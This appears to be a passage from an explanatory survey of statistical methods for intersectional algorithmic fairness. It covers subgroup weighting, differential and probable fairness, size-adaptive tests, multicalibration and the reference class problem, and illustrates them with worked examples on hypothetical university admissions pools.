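The training is adversarial: a second model is trained to detect unfairness in the first. Earlier adversarial methods predict from people's scores whether they belong to a given subgroup, the reverse of an audit that predicts decisions from membership. If the prediction succeeds, the scores differ between members and others. Testing every subgroup this way would require a separate adversary for each. Kim and colleagues use one adversary for the whole family. It adjusts both a function of the scores and a weighted combination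 of all the group memberships to make the two match as closely as possible. The first model is trained to predict well while keeping that match poor. Kim and colleagues prove that their measure of the match is never smaller than the largest gap for any group in the family, so reducing it limits every gap. In a test with artificial groups, raising the number of intersections from 16 to 16,384 increased the running time by only 27 per cent.

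On two large census datasets with few sparse subgroups, the method did about as well as competing methods. On separate test records from the crime data, it balanced accuracy and fairness better than a penalty on single-attribute gaps. It also beat a version of the 2018 approach on single-attribute fairness, but not on subgroup fairness.

That second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kim and colleagues wrote their own version of the 2018 approach, which protects only full intersections. The linear thresholds of the original also include single-attribute groups. In one of their examples, forty people form four intersections of ten, and the model accepts 9, 9, 1 and 1 of them. Each intersection has a share of 0.25 and a gap of 0.4, so share × gap is 0.10. The two favoured intersections together make up everyone with one value of the first attribute. This larger group has the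 same gap but a share of 0.5, which gives 0.20. A rule can therefore pass at γ = 0.15 if the family contains only the intersections and fail once single-attribute groups are added. Although equal rates at every intersection guarantee equal rates for the larger groups they form, small weighted gaps at the intersections can add up to a larger weighted gap for a combined group.

Combining several corrections may help further. *FairSelect* (2026), an evaluation of fairness methods for clinical models, found in experiments on synthetic data that combined methods improved fairness more on average than single ones but modestly reduced performance. The combined effects were not simply the sum of the individual ones, so developers have to test each combination.

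None of these methods solves the problem of very small subgroups. Kim and colleagues lowered the minimum size so that the family included more of them, but the treatment of these subgroups on test data still did not reliably improve. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces SAFER, a training penalty that has almost no effect on a subgroup until the evidence of a gap is stronger than sampling variation would explain. This helps avoid fitting the model to noise, but a real gap in a small subgroup may never produce evidence that strong, and SAFER then does almost nothing to reduce it.

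## How small a protected subgroup can be, and who chooses it

Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of intersections and halves their average size, so n such attributes give 2ⁿ intersections. Many real attributes have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no attributes, such as being white or not, with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 intersections, even without age, which the law also protects. The pool of 400 applicants would leave at least 2,192 of them empty. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) reaches 2,520 combinations with four survey questions, which have six answers for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for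 sexual orientation.

### How many people a check needs

Anyone with the records can count how many green women received offers last year. Estimating how the university's rule treats green women in general is harder, because another year's applicants would have produced a somewhat different rate. If n people from a group apply and a share r of them get in, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

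A range this wide on either side of the observed rate contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples.

If 20 per cent of a group of 100 people are admitted, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 12 and 28 per cent. Cutting the margin to 3 points takes about 680 people. If all 2,592 intersections were equally common, an auditor would need nearly 1.8 million people to reach that precision in each one. Real intersections vary in size, so reaching it in the rarest ones would take far more people.

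Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of the groups that a rule treats the same as everyone else. An auditor who ran 2,592 separate tests on a perfectly fair rule could expect about 130 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent or less. Himmelreich and colleagues recommend it for groups whose memberships are independent. The guarantee also holds for overlapping groups, such as women and Black women, but the correction is then often stricter than necessary.

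The correction makes real unfairness harder to detect. Under Policy A, 10 of the 100 blue women get in, compared with 70 of the other 300 applicants. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 times in 1,000, which is strong evidence if the auditor runs only one test. With 2,592 tests, the corrected threshold is about 2 times in 100,000, so the auditor would have to let Policy A pass.

### Three demands on a fairness measure

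Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that some of them give up the protection they were meant to provide, and set out three demands for judging them:

1. **Minimal justice.** The standard must not be lower for some groups than for others, particularly groups with a history of discrimination. Disadvantaged groups need at least equal weight, though not extra weight.
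2. **Consistent conceptualisation.** A measure must apply its own idea of fairness without exceptions. If the idea is equality, for example, the measure can't allow inequality for a chosen few.
3. **Incentive compatibility.** An institution must not be able to improve its score by collecting less data on a group or by knowingly making wrong predictions.

Statistical parity fails the last demand whenever a university can equalise admission rates only by turning away people it knows to be qualified.

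### Weighting each group by its size

Kearns and colleagues multiply a subgroup's gap by its share of the population and require the result to be at most γ. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. A group a tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times as large. With γ at 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of the population has no protection, because no gap can exceed 1.

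In admissions, even larger groups can lose protection. If the university admits 20 per cent of all applicants, a group with no offers has a gap of 0.2, so the university can reject everyone in any group that makes up 5 per cent of the pool or less. The earlier pool with only 20 green women, all rejected, is exactly at this limit. Their share of 0.05 multiplied by their gap of 0.2 is 0.01. The other three intersections also come to 0.01, so the policy passes.

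*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a rule that accepts 80 per cent of a majority and 10 per cent of a minority. The minority's weighted gap is 0.175 if it makes up half the population but only 0.007 if it makes up 1 per cent, although its members have the same chance of being accepted in both cases.

Himmelreich and colleagues add that the weight discourages data collection. Suppose a model is right about 15 per cent of a group and 85 per cent of people overall. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the institution then collects enough records to raise the group's share to 20 per cent, and accuracy doesn't change, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 (printed as 0.014 in the paper). They tested this on real datasets by adding records from small groups only. The weighted gap rose for every small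 group in two of the four datasets they report in detail, and for nearly all of them, at least at first, in the other two.

This objection applies only if the auditor calculates the group's share from the dataset. Kearns and colleagues define it as a share of the population, and an auditor who has collected extra records on a group can still use its population share. When Himmelreich and colleagues enlarged the whole dataset but kept each group's share the same, the weighted gaps stayed level or fell.

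The objection about minimal justice is harder to answer. Kearns and colleagues defend the weight as statistically necessary, since no sample can show how a rule treats a group with hardly any members. Foulds and colleagues concede that if a standard omits the weight, results from a sample are no longer guaranteed to hold for the population.

A fairness standard has to make some allowance for a group's size, but the allowance should depend on how many members are in the data, not on their share of the population. In a dataset of 10 million applicants, a group with a 0.5 per cent share has 50,000 members, enough to estimate its admission rate to within about a third of a percentage point. With γ at 0.01, the institution could still reject all of them without violating the standard. An auditor with that much data could choose a much smaller γ, because the sampling error in the weighted gap shrinks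 as the dataset grows. The weight does the most harm when people use the same γ for datasets of every size. New York's exemption for categories below 2 per cent of an audit's data has the same flaw.

### Ratios without a weight

Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness, which compares rates directly and ignores group size. For every pair of intersections i and j, and for each decision d, it requires

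e^(−ε) ≤ P(D = d | i) / P(D = d | j) ≤ e^ε

where e is about 2.718 and ε sets the tolerance. If ε is 0, all rates must be equal. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22, except that it covers only favourable decisions, while differential fairness also limits the ratio between rejection rates. Under Policy A the highest admission rate is three times the lowest, so ε is about 1.10. In the example with acceptance rates of 80 and 10 per cent, ε is 2.08 however small the minority is.

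The formula comes from research on privacy. When ε is small, someone who sees only the decision about a person learns little about that person's protected attributes. As with equal rates, a limit that holds for the intersections also holds for single attributes.

Very small groups can make this measure useless. If a lottery gives everyone a 20 per cent chance, a group of five has a one-in-three chance of receiving no offers. The ratio of its admission rate to any other group's is then zero, so a fair lottery fails the standard at every value of ε.

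A common remedy is to add a few imaginary offers and rejections to each group before calculating the rates. Adding one of each to a group of five rejected people gives an admission rate of one in seven, or 14 per cent, while adding a tenth of each gives about 2 per cent. Compared with a group whose rate is 20 per cent, the disparity is a factor of 1.4 in the first case and about 10 in the second, although the data are the same.

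Molina and Loiseau criticise the method for this reason. In their tests on US census data with eight protected attributes, estimates from 2,000 records barely changed when the true unfairness changed. The method also assigns empty groups a rate of 50 per cent, which hides them from the comparison even if the rule would treat their members worst. Molina and Loiseau instead merge attributes into pairs or larger sets for as long as every resulting combination contains enough people, then combine the sets using their single-attribute formula. Their method followed the true values more closely, but it still assumes that the sets are independent.

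### Tolerating unfairness to a few

Molina and Loiseau also question whether a standard should cover every group. They argue that an algorithm is fair to an extent if it discriminates against one person in a thousand, and that the institution might be able to compensate the few people affected. They add that a company has little reason to guarantee fairness to kinds of client it almost never meets.

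Their standard, probable intersectional fairness, has two tolerances. It draws a decision at random, then draws two groups in proportion to how often their members receive that decision, and calculates U, the size of the log ratio between the two groups' rates for it. A rule passes if

P(U > ε) ≤ δ

A simpler version compares each group with the whole population, and δ limits the expected share of people who face a disparity greater than ε. In the earlier pool with 20 green women, the university rejects all the green women but only 80 per cent of applicants overall. The logarithm of the ratio of these two rates is 0.22, so if ε is 0.2, green women face a disparity above the limit and nobody else does. They make up 5 per cent of the pool, so the policy passes if δ is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.04.

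Probable fairness has an advantage over weighting by size because it adds small exclusions together. If an institution excludes 50 different groups, each 0.1 per cent of the population, each group's weighted gap is tiny, so all 50 exclusions can pass an audit that checks one group at a time. Under probable fairness, they total 5 per cent of the population. The standard also works for attributes that vary continuously, such as income, where the worst disparity between any two values can be infinite.

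Himmelreich and colleagues object that the standard is inconsistent because it is based on equality yet permits severe inequality for a few. Molina and Loiseau could answer that they understand fairness as a limit, δ, on how many people suffer serious discrimination, and that they apply this limit to everyone. But the same people could suffer that discrimination every year, and they would probably come from small groups, since a large group would exceed δ by itself. Minimal justice is therefore a more serious problem for the standard than inconsistency.

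### Optimist's and pessimist's tests

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a model works well enough for every group instead of equally well. An institution chooses a minimum level of performance, c, such as 70 per cent accuracy. For each group, the auditor calculates a range of plausible values:

accuracy ± 1.64 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

The optimist's test treats the model as fair unless some group's whole range lies below c, while the pessimist's test treats it as unfair unless every group's whole range lies above c.

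| Group | Plausible accuracy | Optimist, c = 70% | Pessimist, c = 70% |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 10 people, 5 judged correctly | 24% to 76% | Pass | Fail |
| 10 people, 8 judged correctly | 59% to 100% | Pass | Fail |
| 100 people, 50 judged correctly | 42% to 58% | Fail | Fail |
| 100 people, 80 judged correctly | 73% to 87% | Pass | Pass |

With ten people, the verdict in these examples depends on the auditor's choice of test, not on the model's performance. That choice therefore matters most for the smallest groups. Under the optimist's test, the burden of proof falls on the people who may have been harmed, while under the pessimist's test it falls on the institution, which can usually collect more data. Himmelreich and colleagues consider the pessimist's test more suitable where the ethical risks are high.

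Both tests satisfy minimal justice, because they require the same minimum number of people for every group, whatever its share of the total. The optimist's test may fail on incentives, since an institution with few records on a group is unlikely to fail the test, and collecting more data could reveal a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect on 18 datasets by gradually adding records from the worst-placed groups. The score generally rose as the data grew, even under the optimist's test. But they measured accuracy partly on the records they had used for training, so the result may not hold for new people.

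The formula also fails for very small groups. If a group has one member and the model judges that person correctly, the margin of error is zero, so the group passes even the pessimist's test. A minimum standard also allows large inequalities between groups that meet it. A model that was 99 per cent accurate for blue men and 75 per cent accurate for green women could pass both tests.

### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

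In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) return to equality, comparing a subgroup's acceptance rate with the rate for everyone outside it. They use a standard formula for the margin of error if each group has at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people. If any of these counts is lower, they use Bayesian simulation, which draws thousands of pairs of acceptance rates that are plausible given the data, calculates the gap for each pair, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the gaps. If that range excludes zero, the auditor reports a violation.

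Under Policy A, the range for blue women is roughly 5 to 20 points below other applicants, so the test flags the policy as long as the auditor tests only a few groups.

Below a certain size, a group cannot produce a statistically significant result, however badly the institution treats it. If a rule rejects half the population, the test flags a disadvantage in a group of ten only when at least nine members are rejected. If the rule rejects 80 per cent of the population, a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 16 members for the test to flag it, and at 90 per cent it needs at least 35. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls sizes below this limit the "no-power zone".

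The following table compares the methods on a pool of 400 applicants in which 20 per cent are admitted overall but no green woman receives an offer. A fair lottery would reject every green woman about 1 per cent of the time if there were 20 of them, and about 33 per cent of the time if there were five.

| Standard applied to green women | 20 green women | 5 green women |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by size, γ = 0.01 | Pass | Pass |
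| Differential fairness, without smoothing | Fail at every ε | Fail at every ε |
| Probable fairness, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 | Pass | Pass |
| Size-adaptive test, 5 per cent level | Violation | No conclusion |

Only the size-adaptive test distinguishes strong evidence of unfairness from weak evidence. Its result for the five women does not show that the university treated them fairly, although an institution could easily present it that way.

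Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on COMPAS data and US census income data. They trained and audited models on 20 random divisions of each dataset. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in roughly half of the divisions, but the evidence was never strong enough for their test to flag a violation. In the income data, their test flagged a large subgroup whose gap was below the limit. They report that no single value of γ separated the groups their test flagged from the others. That comparison doesn't prove their test is better, because the test itself determined which groups counted as violations.

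A statistically significant gap may not be important. With a million people in each of two groups, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in admission rates is significant. An auditor who uses these tests still needs to decide how large a gap matters.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds on the size-adaptive test by scoring the size of a gap. The score, called significant excess, is the distance between zero and the nearer end of the gap's plausible range. For blue women under Policy A, it is about 5 points. The paper's training penalty, SAFER, also acts mainly on gaps larger than sampling variation would explain.

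The researchers tested SAFER against other methods on five datasets. They required each method to halve the average significant excess in equal opportunity relative to a model trained without a fairness penalty, then compared prediction errors. SAFER had the lowest error on all five datasets. Its lead was largest on the income data, where the 228 subgroups averaged only 20 training records each. On the German Credit data, it practically tied with a simpler penalty on squared gaps.

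A further experiment on German Credit shows that training a model to correct gaps that may be noise can destroy nearly all of its ability to predict. Almost none of the gaps in that dataset were statistically significant. With SAFER's significance threshold in place, the error stayed at about 0.53 as the researchers increased the weight on fairness to 20. When they removed the threshold, the error rose to 0.69, which is what a model would score by giving everyone a 50 per cent chance.

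These results favour SAFER partly because of how the researchers scored them. Significant excess is zero for any gap that the data cannot confirm, so it does not penalise a method for ignoring real but unconfirmed unfairness in small groups.

### Which attributes should count?

Deciding which attributes deserve protection takes more than better statistics. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that researchers have reduced intersectionality to combinations of attributes and neglected the systems of oppression that make those attributes matter. Face recognition, for instance, works badly for Black women partly because the training data contain few pictures of them. Equalising error rates would not change the causes to which Kong traces this shortage: the people who collect the pictures, the lack of diversity among engineers and the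 labour market that employs both groups.

Kong then poses a dilemma for anyone who defines fairness as parity among subgroups:

1. Race and sex are not the only attributes that can affect a decision. Age, disability, education, first language and many others can too.
2. If every combination deserves protection, the division never stops. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already give more than a billion subgroups, most of them empty.
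3. If only some combinations deserve protection, someone has to choose them.
4. Without an account of oppression, that choice is arbitrary. It repeats the mistake of checking race and sex separately, because it again looks for unfairness only in groups selected in advance.

In Kong's example, a company trains a hiring algorithm on its past employees. Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities had usually succeeded there, but Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees had not. The algorithm learns to favor applicants from the first group. The company must decide whether the second group needs protection, as Asian women do, or whether its poor record is a coincidence.

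Kearns and colleagues limit their standard to families of subgroups simple enough to audit reliably. Kong replies that statistical convenience is no reason to deny a group protection, especially when the group has few members in the data because of oppression. This is a good objection to treating a small group as unimportant, but it confuses the choice of which attributes to protect with the choice of how to combine them. The limit on complexity concerns only how to combine them. Kearns and colleagues leave the choice of attributes to others, so their limit does not address Kong's question about which groups deserve protection.

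Researchers can take their list of protected groups from the law, which is public and enforceable in court. But Kong points out that legal protection against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity is recent, so a researcher who relied on the law a few decades ago would have left out groups defined by those traits.

Wu and colleagues ask what moral reason there could be for stopping at any particular level of detail. To settle such disputes, they generally propose defining fairness narrowly for each institution, based on its history, and explaining the choice publicly. They think a southern US college that discriminated against Black students until the 1970s should use a different model from a historically Black college. They also worry that a thousand or more fairness constraints could leave no good solution. The experiments with exact search are somewhat reassuring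 on this point, because they used at most 47 constraints for millions of subgroups.

Kong would start by asking how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression enter a system, and would have researchers work with the communities the system affects. What researchers learn this way can identify specific groups. Himmelreich and colleagues mention discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing, French people of North African descent in employment, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. A list of every ethnic group in every country would include these groups but give no reason to examine them first.

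Some groups are missing from the data altogether. Kong cites the designer and scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and describes going through airport body scanners. The operator must press a button for "male" or "female", and either choice can make the machine report an anomaly. An auditor cannot compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers if the system records only men and women, so someone has to recognise the category before any statistical method can protect the people in it.

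Even if Kong's argument is right, a list of protected attributes can stop somewhere without being arbitrary, because an account of oppression supplies reasons for the list, and so can law or an institution's history. Kong gives no rule for deciding how much oppression an attribute must involve before it counts, so people who accept the whole critique could still disagree about which attributes belong on the list.

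Having reasons to choose particular groups also helps with the statistics, because the auditor can test fewer groups. If an auditor names ten groups in advance, the Bonferroni correction requires a result that chance would produce at most 5 times in 1,000. The result for blue women under Policy A, which chance would produce about 4 times in 1,000, meets that requirement but falls far short when the auditor tests 2,592 groups.

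But a short list can miss a group that nobody expected to fare badly. In the experiment with 361,000 résumés, GPT-3.5 gave its lowest scores to Black men, not Black women. An auditor with enough data can guard against this by searching widely in one half of the records, then testing the few worst-treated groups in the other half. In Kong's example, this procedure could confirm that the algorithm disfavours Asian citizens with West Coast degrees. Whether the company owes them a remedy would depend on why such employees had done badly there.

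## Whether ever finer groups lead to individual fairness

If an auditor keeps dividing groups, each group eventually contains one person, but not every group standard then becomes individual fairness. Equal admission rates, calibration and similar treatment each become a different requirement when groups shrink to one person. Error rates fit fairly well on a single scale running from group to subgroup to individual fairness. Kearns and colleagues encourage the idea of such a scale by describing their subgroup standard as an "interpolation" between equal error rates for large groups and an individual notion of fairness.

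### Equal rates in a group of one

For a group of one, Kearns and colleagues replace the error rate with the person's chance of an offer under the rule. Equal false positive rates then require every unqualified applicant to have the same chance, q, and equal false negative rates require every qualified applicant to have the same chance, p. Requiring p to be at least q as well gives meritocratic fairness, the standard of Joseph and colleagues, for yes-or-no decisions.

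A lottery among all 160 qualified applicants passes this standard. Policy B, the alphabetical rule, fails it. Policy A also fails, because even if the university draws lots within each intersection, a qualified blue man has a 75 per cent chance and a qualified blue woman has 25 per cent.

Statistical parity, which requires equal admission rates, has a different limit. When each group is a single person, it requires everyone to have the same chance of admission, qualified or not. Only constant rules, such as a lottery among all 400 applicants, satisfy this, so the lottery among the qualified violates it.

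An auditor can estimate a large group's false positive rate from records of who got in and who was qualified. But the auditor can't estimate one person's chance of getting in from these records, because they contain only one decision about each person. A fair lottery and Policy B both give places to 80 of the 160 qualified applicants, so the auditor has to know how the rule works to tell them apart. The institution also has to know how qualified each person is, so Joseph and colleagues make assumptions about how people's features relate to their results.

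Subgroup fairness avoids such assumptions by not dividing people all the way down to individuals. Policy B admits Adams and rejects Young, but both are green women, so no subgroup defined by colour and sex can separate them. With these subgroups, Policy B passes for every family of subgroups and every value of γ, the amount of unfairness allowed.

Treating surnames as a protected attribute would create groups of one, but with γ at 0.01 the weighting by size would leave them unprotected. An audit could still detect Policy B by checking a much larger group, such as the 200 applicants in the first half of the alphabet. If surnames are unrelated to qualification, about 40 per cent of those applicants get in and almost nobody in the second half does, which gives a share × gap of about 0.10, well above γ.

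### Calibration in every identifiable group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large family. Let S be a group and v a predicted probability. Let p* be a person's true probability, meaning the chance of the outcome given everything the algorithm knows about that person. The condition is

|v − average p* among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

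for every S in the family and every v, where α is the tolerance. The condition may fail for a fraction α of each group, because some predicted values apply to very few people.

The family can include any sufficiently large group that a simple computation can pick out, for example by combining four characteristics. The characteristics need not be protected attributes, so the family can include green women with high marks.

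Such groups matter because a prediction can be right about a group on average and still harm many of its members. In the UNEQUAL pool, 20 of the 100 green women are qualified, but suppose the admissions office doesn't know which ones. Suppose also that 20 green women have high marks, and that 16 of them are qualified, compared with 4 of the other 80. If the office gives every green woman a score of 0.2, the scores are perfectly calibrated for green women but far too low for those with high marks. Multicalibration over a family of groups that includes the green women with high marks requires scores of about 0.8 for them and 0.05 for the others.

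Calibration also prevents the opposite mistake of inventing differences that do not exist. Suppose everyone in a group has a one-half probability of the outcome, and an algorithm predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The average prediction is correct, but the algorithm has separated people who have the same probability. The predictions are not calibrated, because on average only half of the people with a prediction of 1 will have the outcome.

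Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reach multicalibration by repeated correction:

1. Start by predicting 0.5 for everyone.
2. Look for a group, and a predicted value within it, for which the prediction is too far from the true average.
3. Move the prediction for everyone in that category by the difference.
4. Stop when no such category remains.

The following table shows the procedure applied to the UNEQUAL pool, assuming the office knows only colour and sex. Women come first because 30 per cent of them are qualified. The office then checks blue and green applicants separately at each predicted value.

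| Predictions | Blue men | Blue women | Green men | Green women | Total squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| After correcting women | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 |
| After correcting by colour | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column is the sum of the squared differences between predictions and true probabilities for all 400 applicants. Correcting the predictions for n people by the exact error, δ, lowers this total by n × δ². For example, correcting the predictions for the 200 women by 0.2 lowers it by 8. The total cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must stop. If every category it checks contains at least a quarter of the population and α is 0.1, it stops after fewer than 100 corrections, however many groups the family contains.

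The same reasoning explains why a developer can make any predictor multicalibrated with at most a small increase in squared error, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove. Large corrections make the predictions more accurate. By contrast, equalising false positive rates across subgroups made predictions on the crime data less accurate.

When each group is a single person, multicalibration requires each prediction to equal that person's true probability, but it does not require equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cities. A forecaster gives city A an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20 per cent chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city. But the mayor of A can complain that the forecast chance of rain on sunny days was 80 per cent in A and only 20 per cent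 in B. The forecaster can answer that nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee similar treatment either. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that, in many applications, the distance between two people could be the difference between their true probabilities. Perfectly accurate predictions then satisfy the Lipschitz condition, because they differ by exactly that distance. The same predictions could violate the condition under a metric adjusted for unjust schooling, which Binns allows. Multicalibration also doesn't constrain the decisions based on predictions, so a university that knows exactly who is qualified can still choose among them alphabetically.

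Similar treatment does not guarantee accuracy either. Predicting 0.4 for everyone in the UNEQUAL pool satisfies the Lipschitz condition under every metric, but the prediction is wrong for blue men and green women.

The data needed also rule out groups of one. If γ now stands for the smallest group's share of the population, the procedure needs a number of examples on the order of

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

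Doubling the number of groups only slightly increases the number of examples needed, but halving the smallest group's share of the population multiplies it by about 2.8. In a population of N people, a group of one has a share of 1/N, so the formula gives a requirement of more than N^1.5 examples, which is more than the number of people.

### Similar treatment of sets of pairs

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, apply the idea behind multicalibration to the Lipschitz condition. Their standard, metric multifairness, does not require anyone to write down the whole similarity metric. A panel supplies distances for a random sample of pairs, and the standard limits average differences over large sets of pairs, called comparisons. For every comparison S in a chosen collection,

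average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ

where f(x) and f(y) are the two people's chances, d is the distance between them and τ is the tolerance. If the collection contains every single pair, this is the Lipschitz condition with a margin of τ. Shrinking the comparisons therefore does lead to individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues defined it, but only because the standard measured similarity from the beginning.

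Comparisons between whole groups give individuals only weak protection. Suppose the distance between two people in the UNEQUAL pool is 0 if they are equally qualified and 1 otherwise. A man and a woman drawn at random differ in qualification half the time, so the average distance between men and women is 0.5. The university could give every man a 40 per cent chance of a place and every woman none. The average difference in treatment would be 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so the rule would pass even though it prefers unqualified men to qualified women. It would fail a comparison limited to qualified men and qualified women, because the average distance between them is 0 and the difference in treatment is still 0.4.

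A comparison with a small average distance protects most of its pairs. If the average distance is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the chances within a pair can differ by at most 0.05 on average, so at most half of the pairs can differ by 0.1 or more. Nobody has to know in advance which comparisons have small average distances. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a rich collection of comparisons, restricted to those that a limited computation can describe.

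Policy B fails metric multifairness well before the comparisons shrink to single pairs. The 160 qualified applicants in the EQUAL pool form 12,720 pairs. In 6,400 of these, one person is certain of a place and the other has no chance, so the average difference in treatment is about 0.5, while the average distance is 0. Policy B still satisfies equal opportunity among these applicants because that standard compares group averages, in which the treatment of Adams and Young cancels out. Metric multifairness averages the differences between people, which cannot cancel. Changing what a standard compares can therefore reveal unfairness without dividing the population more finely.

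Having a panel judge a random sample of pairs is still impractical when a comparison contains only one pair. The number of judgements needed is on the order of log(number of comparisons) / (γ × τ²), where γ is the smallest comparison's share of all pairs. If τ is 0.1 and each comparison contains a tenth of the pairs, the panel needs on the order of 1,000 times the logarithm. If a comparison contains just one of the pool's 79,800 pairs, it needs about 8 million times the logarithm, so the panel would do better to judge every pair directly.

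### One person, many probabilities

Multicalibration treats a person's true probability as a fact that predictions should match. Philosophers have long doubted that data can identify this probability. A statistician estimates the probability of an event in one person's life from how often it happens in a group to which that person belongs. But everyone belongs to many groups, and the frequencies differ between them. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn described in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach later named. In an example from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), two insurers calculate different risks for a client because one knows only his age and the other knows only that he is a man.

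Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the problem to group calibration. Many writers defend calibration by saying that it makes a score mean the same thing for people of different groups. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives Emily, a white woman aged 20, a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome has these frequencies:

| Group to which Emily belongs | Share with the outcome |
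|---|---:|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The frequency is also 80 per cent for Black people and for people aged 35, so the algorithm is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together, but not by sex. Calibration by race therefore determines what Emily's 8 means only if race is the right group for judging her. Hu adds that someone who knew the right group for every person would already know everyone's probability, and would not need calibration to interpret the scores.

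Using the narrowest group would give Emily 70 per cent, but her school, postcode and medical history can narrow it further. With enough details, the group contains only Emily, and its frequency is 0 or 100 per cent, depending on an outcome nobody has seen yet. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group. Multicalibration covers many of the groups Emily belongs to, but Hu argues that it settles what her score means only to the extent that it comes close to solving the reference class problem.

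More data of the same kind might not help. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe two worlds. In one, every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Records of dates and rain look the same in both worlds.

Similarity is ambiguous in the same way. If the university knows only that 20 of 100 green women will succeed, each woman might have a 20 per cent chance, or 20 might be certain to succeed and the other 80 certain to fail. A metric that measures differences in true probability puts every pair of green women at distance 0 in the first case and some pairs at distance 1 in the second. The university avoids this problem with the pool of 400 only because it knows who is qualified.

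Statisticians can instead start from forecasts for individuals and test them against groups. *On Individual Risk* (2014), by Philip Dawid, contrasts this approach with the usual inference from groups to individuals. A weather forecaster may announce any probability of rain for tomorrow, but over many days those probabilities have to be consistent with how often it rains. These frequencies severely limit which forecasts are believable, though they do not prove any single one correct.

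Höltgen (2026) goes further in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, arguing that every probability depends on a method of prediction. Someone has to choose what to record about a case and how to turn the record into a number. When doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer, they presumably classed her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation, but other doctors could have classed her differently. For Höltgen, such numbers are useful because calibrated predictions for a set of cases add up to the number of events that occur in the set.

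That is enough for an insurer setting its total premiums or a university planning how many students will graduate. It is less useful to a person who wants to know whether a prediction about them was fair, because calibration indicates how many events will occur but not which ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* similarly concludes that nobody can test whether an insurance premium matches the client's individual risk, as actuarial fairness requires.

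### Reconciling rival forecasts

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to justify choosing one model over the other, and raises the worry that predictions about individuals are arbitrary. Roth and colleagues show that large disagreements can be resolved, because the cases where the models disagree show where to look for errors.

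Their procedure finds the people for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen margin and splits them into two groups, according to which model's prediction is higher. If there are many such people, at least one group is large enough for the data to give a good estimate of its true average. The two models predict different averages for that group, so at least one of them is wrong. The procedure corrects the wrong model, as in multicalibration, and repeats the search. Each correction lowers a model's squared error, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds.

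In the UNEQUAL pool, suppose one model uses only colour and the other only sex.

| Predicted chance of being qualified | Blue men | Blue women | Green men | Green women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sex model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both models after reconciliation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Share actually qualified | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The models are equally accurate but disagree about blue women and green men. In the data, 40 per cent of each of these groups is qualified, so both models are wrong about both groups. Correcting these errors makes the models agree fully and halves their squared error. But they still underrate blue men and overrate green women, because they agreed about those groups from the start. Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees that models will agree but not that they will be correct.

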